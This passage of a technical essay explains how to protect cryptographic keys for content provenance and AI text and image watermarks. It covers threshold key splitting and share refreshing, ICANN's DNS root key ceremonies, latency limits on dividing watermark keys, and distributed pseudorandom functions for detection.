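| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 23% |

When the shared event is included, requiring a fourth holder reduces the risk only from 1.1% to 1.0%, a much smaller improvement than when it is left out, and makes the key unavailable about twenty times as often. A company that already requires three of five holders should instead make them more different from each other, with separate suppliers, administrators and countries, because five servers under one administrator are close to a single holder.

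A divided key also becomes less safe over time, because a patient thief can collect shares one by one. Over ten years, each holder's chance of losing its share rises to 40%, and the chance that at least three do rises to 32%, even if no single event exposes several shares at once. The holders can reduce this risk by refreshing their shares. They jointly create shares of zero and add them to their existing ones, which changes every share but leaves the key and its certificate the same. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so the thief has to get three between one refresh and the next. Refreshing every year lowers the ten-year risk to about 1.2%, provided that the holders delete their old shares.

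### The internet's root key

Control of the root key for the internet's domain name system has been divided since 2010. The system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and the signatures on everything below the root depend on this single key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the system, keeps copies of the key in HSMs at guarded sites in California and Virginia.

Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community, called crypto officers, and at least three of them must take part before staff can activate the HSM there. Another seven volunteers hold smartcards for recovering a backup, and five of them must take part in a recovery. About four times a year, crypto officers and staff hold a key ceremony, following a published script and streaming it online. The root key signs the working keys for the next three months. The company Verisign holds the working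 keys and uses them for everyday signing.

A certificate authority for Content Credentials could copy most of this, since it also has a root key that it rarely needs. Outside witnesses and a public recording would make it hard to misuse that key secretly, but they might not catch a technical mistake like eMudhra's.

ICANN's arrangement is weaker than a threshold signature in one respect, because the whole root key exists inside each HSM. The volunteers only control access to the device, through smartcards kept in a safe. The key's protection therefore depends on locks and procedures, which were disrupted twice in 2020. In February a safe wouldn't open, and the ceremony had to wait until a locksmith drilled it. In April the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so some of them sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. ICANN produced signatures to cover nine months instead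 of three, in case nobody could travel later that year.

This was a sensible response, but it left ICANN's staff with everything needed to use the root key, and the main remaining check was that people were watching. A group of provenance keyholders should agree in advance on what happens when they can't meet. FROST would help, because it lets keyholders sign from different continents.

A root key can still be hard to replace when control of it is divided. ICANN delayed its first replacement of the DNS root key by a year, to October 2018, because measurements suggested that some networks weren't ready for the new key.

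### Why a text watermark can't wait for a quorum

ICANN's volunteers can take a day to approve three months of signatures, but a chatbot uses its watermark key for every token, many times a second.

Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second, or one every 10 milliseconds, and a request to keyholders in other countries takes 50 milliseconds. Each token would then take 60 milliseconds, and an answer that took ten seconds would take a minute. The software can't request the values in advance, because each one depends on the previous four tokens, which the model hasn't written yet. Keyholders in the same data center could answer in well under a millisecond, but they would probably share a building, an administrator and a government.

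The key also has to work wherever the model runs. Anthropic applies its text watermark to Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Content Credentials appear only on platforms where Claude can create files, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. InfoQ (2026) reports that the watermark is applied as the software picks each token, on partner clouds as elsewhere, and adds no delay. The key, or something that does its job, is therefore almost certainly on or very near the machines that run the model. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly how it protects the key there.

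Anthropic could use processors that encrypt their memory, so that the cloud company's administrators can't easily read the key. Such processors make theft harder, though researchers have repeatedly found flaws in them. Anthropic could also give each cloud its own key. A thief at one cloud company could then forge only that cloud's mark, and Anthropic could tell from the forgeries where the leak was.

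The cost of separate keys is modest. Three clouds and Anthropic's own servers, with a new key each month for two years, would need

4 × 24 = 96 keys

In the earlier SynthID-Text example, a detector that kept its overall false-alarm rate at 1 in 10,000 needed 414 words to test for 24 keys. It would need about 469 words, or 13% more, to test for 96 keys.

A provider could calculate all these keys from one master secret by hashing the secret together with the name of the cloud and the month. Someone who stole one month's key couldn't calculate the master secret from it. But anyone with the master secret could calculate every key, past and future, so the provider should use this method only if it keeps the master secret offline, divides it with Shamir's method and never sends it to the machines that generate text.

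Images leave more time because a generator typically takes seconds to make one. It could wait a tenth of a second while several keyholders jointly produced the hidden payload. *SynthID-Image* also mentions putting a digital signature in the payload so that anyone could check it. A 512-bit signature wouldn't fit in Google's 136-bit payload, so this would need a larger payload.

### Dividing the detector

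Detection can usually wait a second or two, so a provider has more freedom there. The right tool is a distributed pseudorandom function, which Moni Naor, Benny Pinkas and Omer Reingold developed in 1999. A pseudorandom function turns an input and a secret key into a number that looks random to anyone without the key. SynthID-Text uses one to turn the last four tokens into a seed. In the distributed version, several holders compute the output together, and none of them ever has the whole key.

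A simple version uses the same curve arithmetic as the signatures. A public hash function assigns a curve point P(x) to each four-token sequence x, and the watermark's seed comes from

F(x) = k × P(x)

Each holder multiplies P(x) by its own share and returns the result. Whoever runs the test combines three answers with the usual weights:

3 × (k₁ × P(x)) − 3 × (k₂ × P(x)) + k₃ × P(x) = k × P(x)

A 400-token text needs about 400 of these values. Because the text already exists, the tester can request them all in one message to each holder. The tester can also disguise the points with a random multiplier and remove it afterwards, so the holders learn only the text's approximate length.

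Splitting would be particularly valuable for retired keys, which only the detector still needs. If the provider split each key among different organisations on the day it retired the key, and deleted every complete copy, a thief would have to break into several of them to forge old marks. No provider is known to do this.

One obstacle is that the generator must use the same kind of function from the start, and SynthID-Text as published uses a different one, which the keyholders could evaluate jointly only with slower and more complicated methods. Another is that the tester sees the value for every position in the text, and such detailed results helped forgers a great deal in experiments by Milis and colleagues. One of the keyholders or another trusted service should therefore do the combining and give the public only a yes or no answer.

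The last obstacle is the volume of checks. *SynthID-Image* expects detectors to run far more often than the software that adds marks, because social networks and search engines may eventually check most of what people share. Sending every post to three independent organisations would be slow and expensive. Platforms could instead use an ordinary fast detector for the current key and reserve the divided detector for older content and disputes.

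### Which keys to keep offline or divide

How often someone needs a key largely determines how its owner can protect it.

| Key | How often someone needs it | Keep it offline? | Divide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority's root key | A few times a year | Yes | Yes, with outside keyholders |
| Certificate authority's issuing key | For every new certificate | No | Yes, among separate sites or teams |
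| Timestamp authority's key | For every timestamp | No | Yes, preferably among separate organisations |
| Newspaper's signing key | For every published picture | No | Yes, among editors |
| AI company's signing key | For every generated file | No | Only if each holder checks the request separately |
| Camera's or phone's signing key | For every photograph | No | No |
| Current text watermark key | For every token | No | Only the backup |
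| Retired watermark key | For every test of old content | Only the backup | Yes, if the watermark's design allows it |

The timestamp authority's key may be the best candidate for threshold signing, since C2PA has no good way to deal with the theft of that key. A delay of a second rarely matters for a timestamp. Each holder can also check the request against its own clock and refuse to sign a false date.

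Camera and phone keys are among the hardest to divide, because a photographer at a protest can't wait for three organisations to approve each shot and may not have a signal. Dividing the key between the phone and its maker's server would let the maker stop a stolen phone from signing, but a government could then order the maker to do the same to a journalist's phone.
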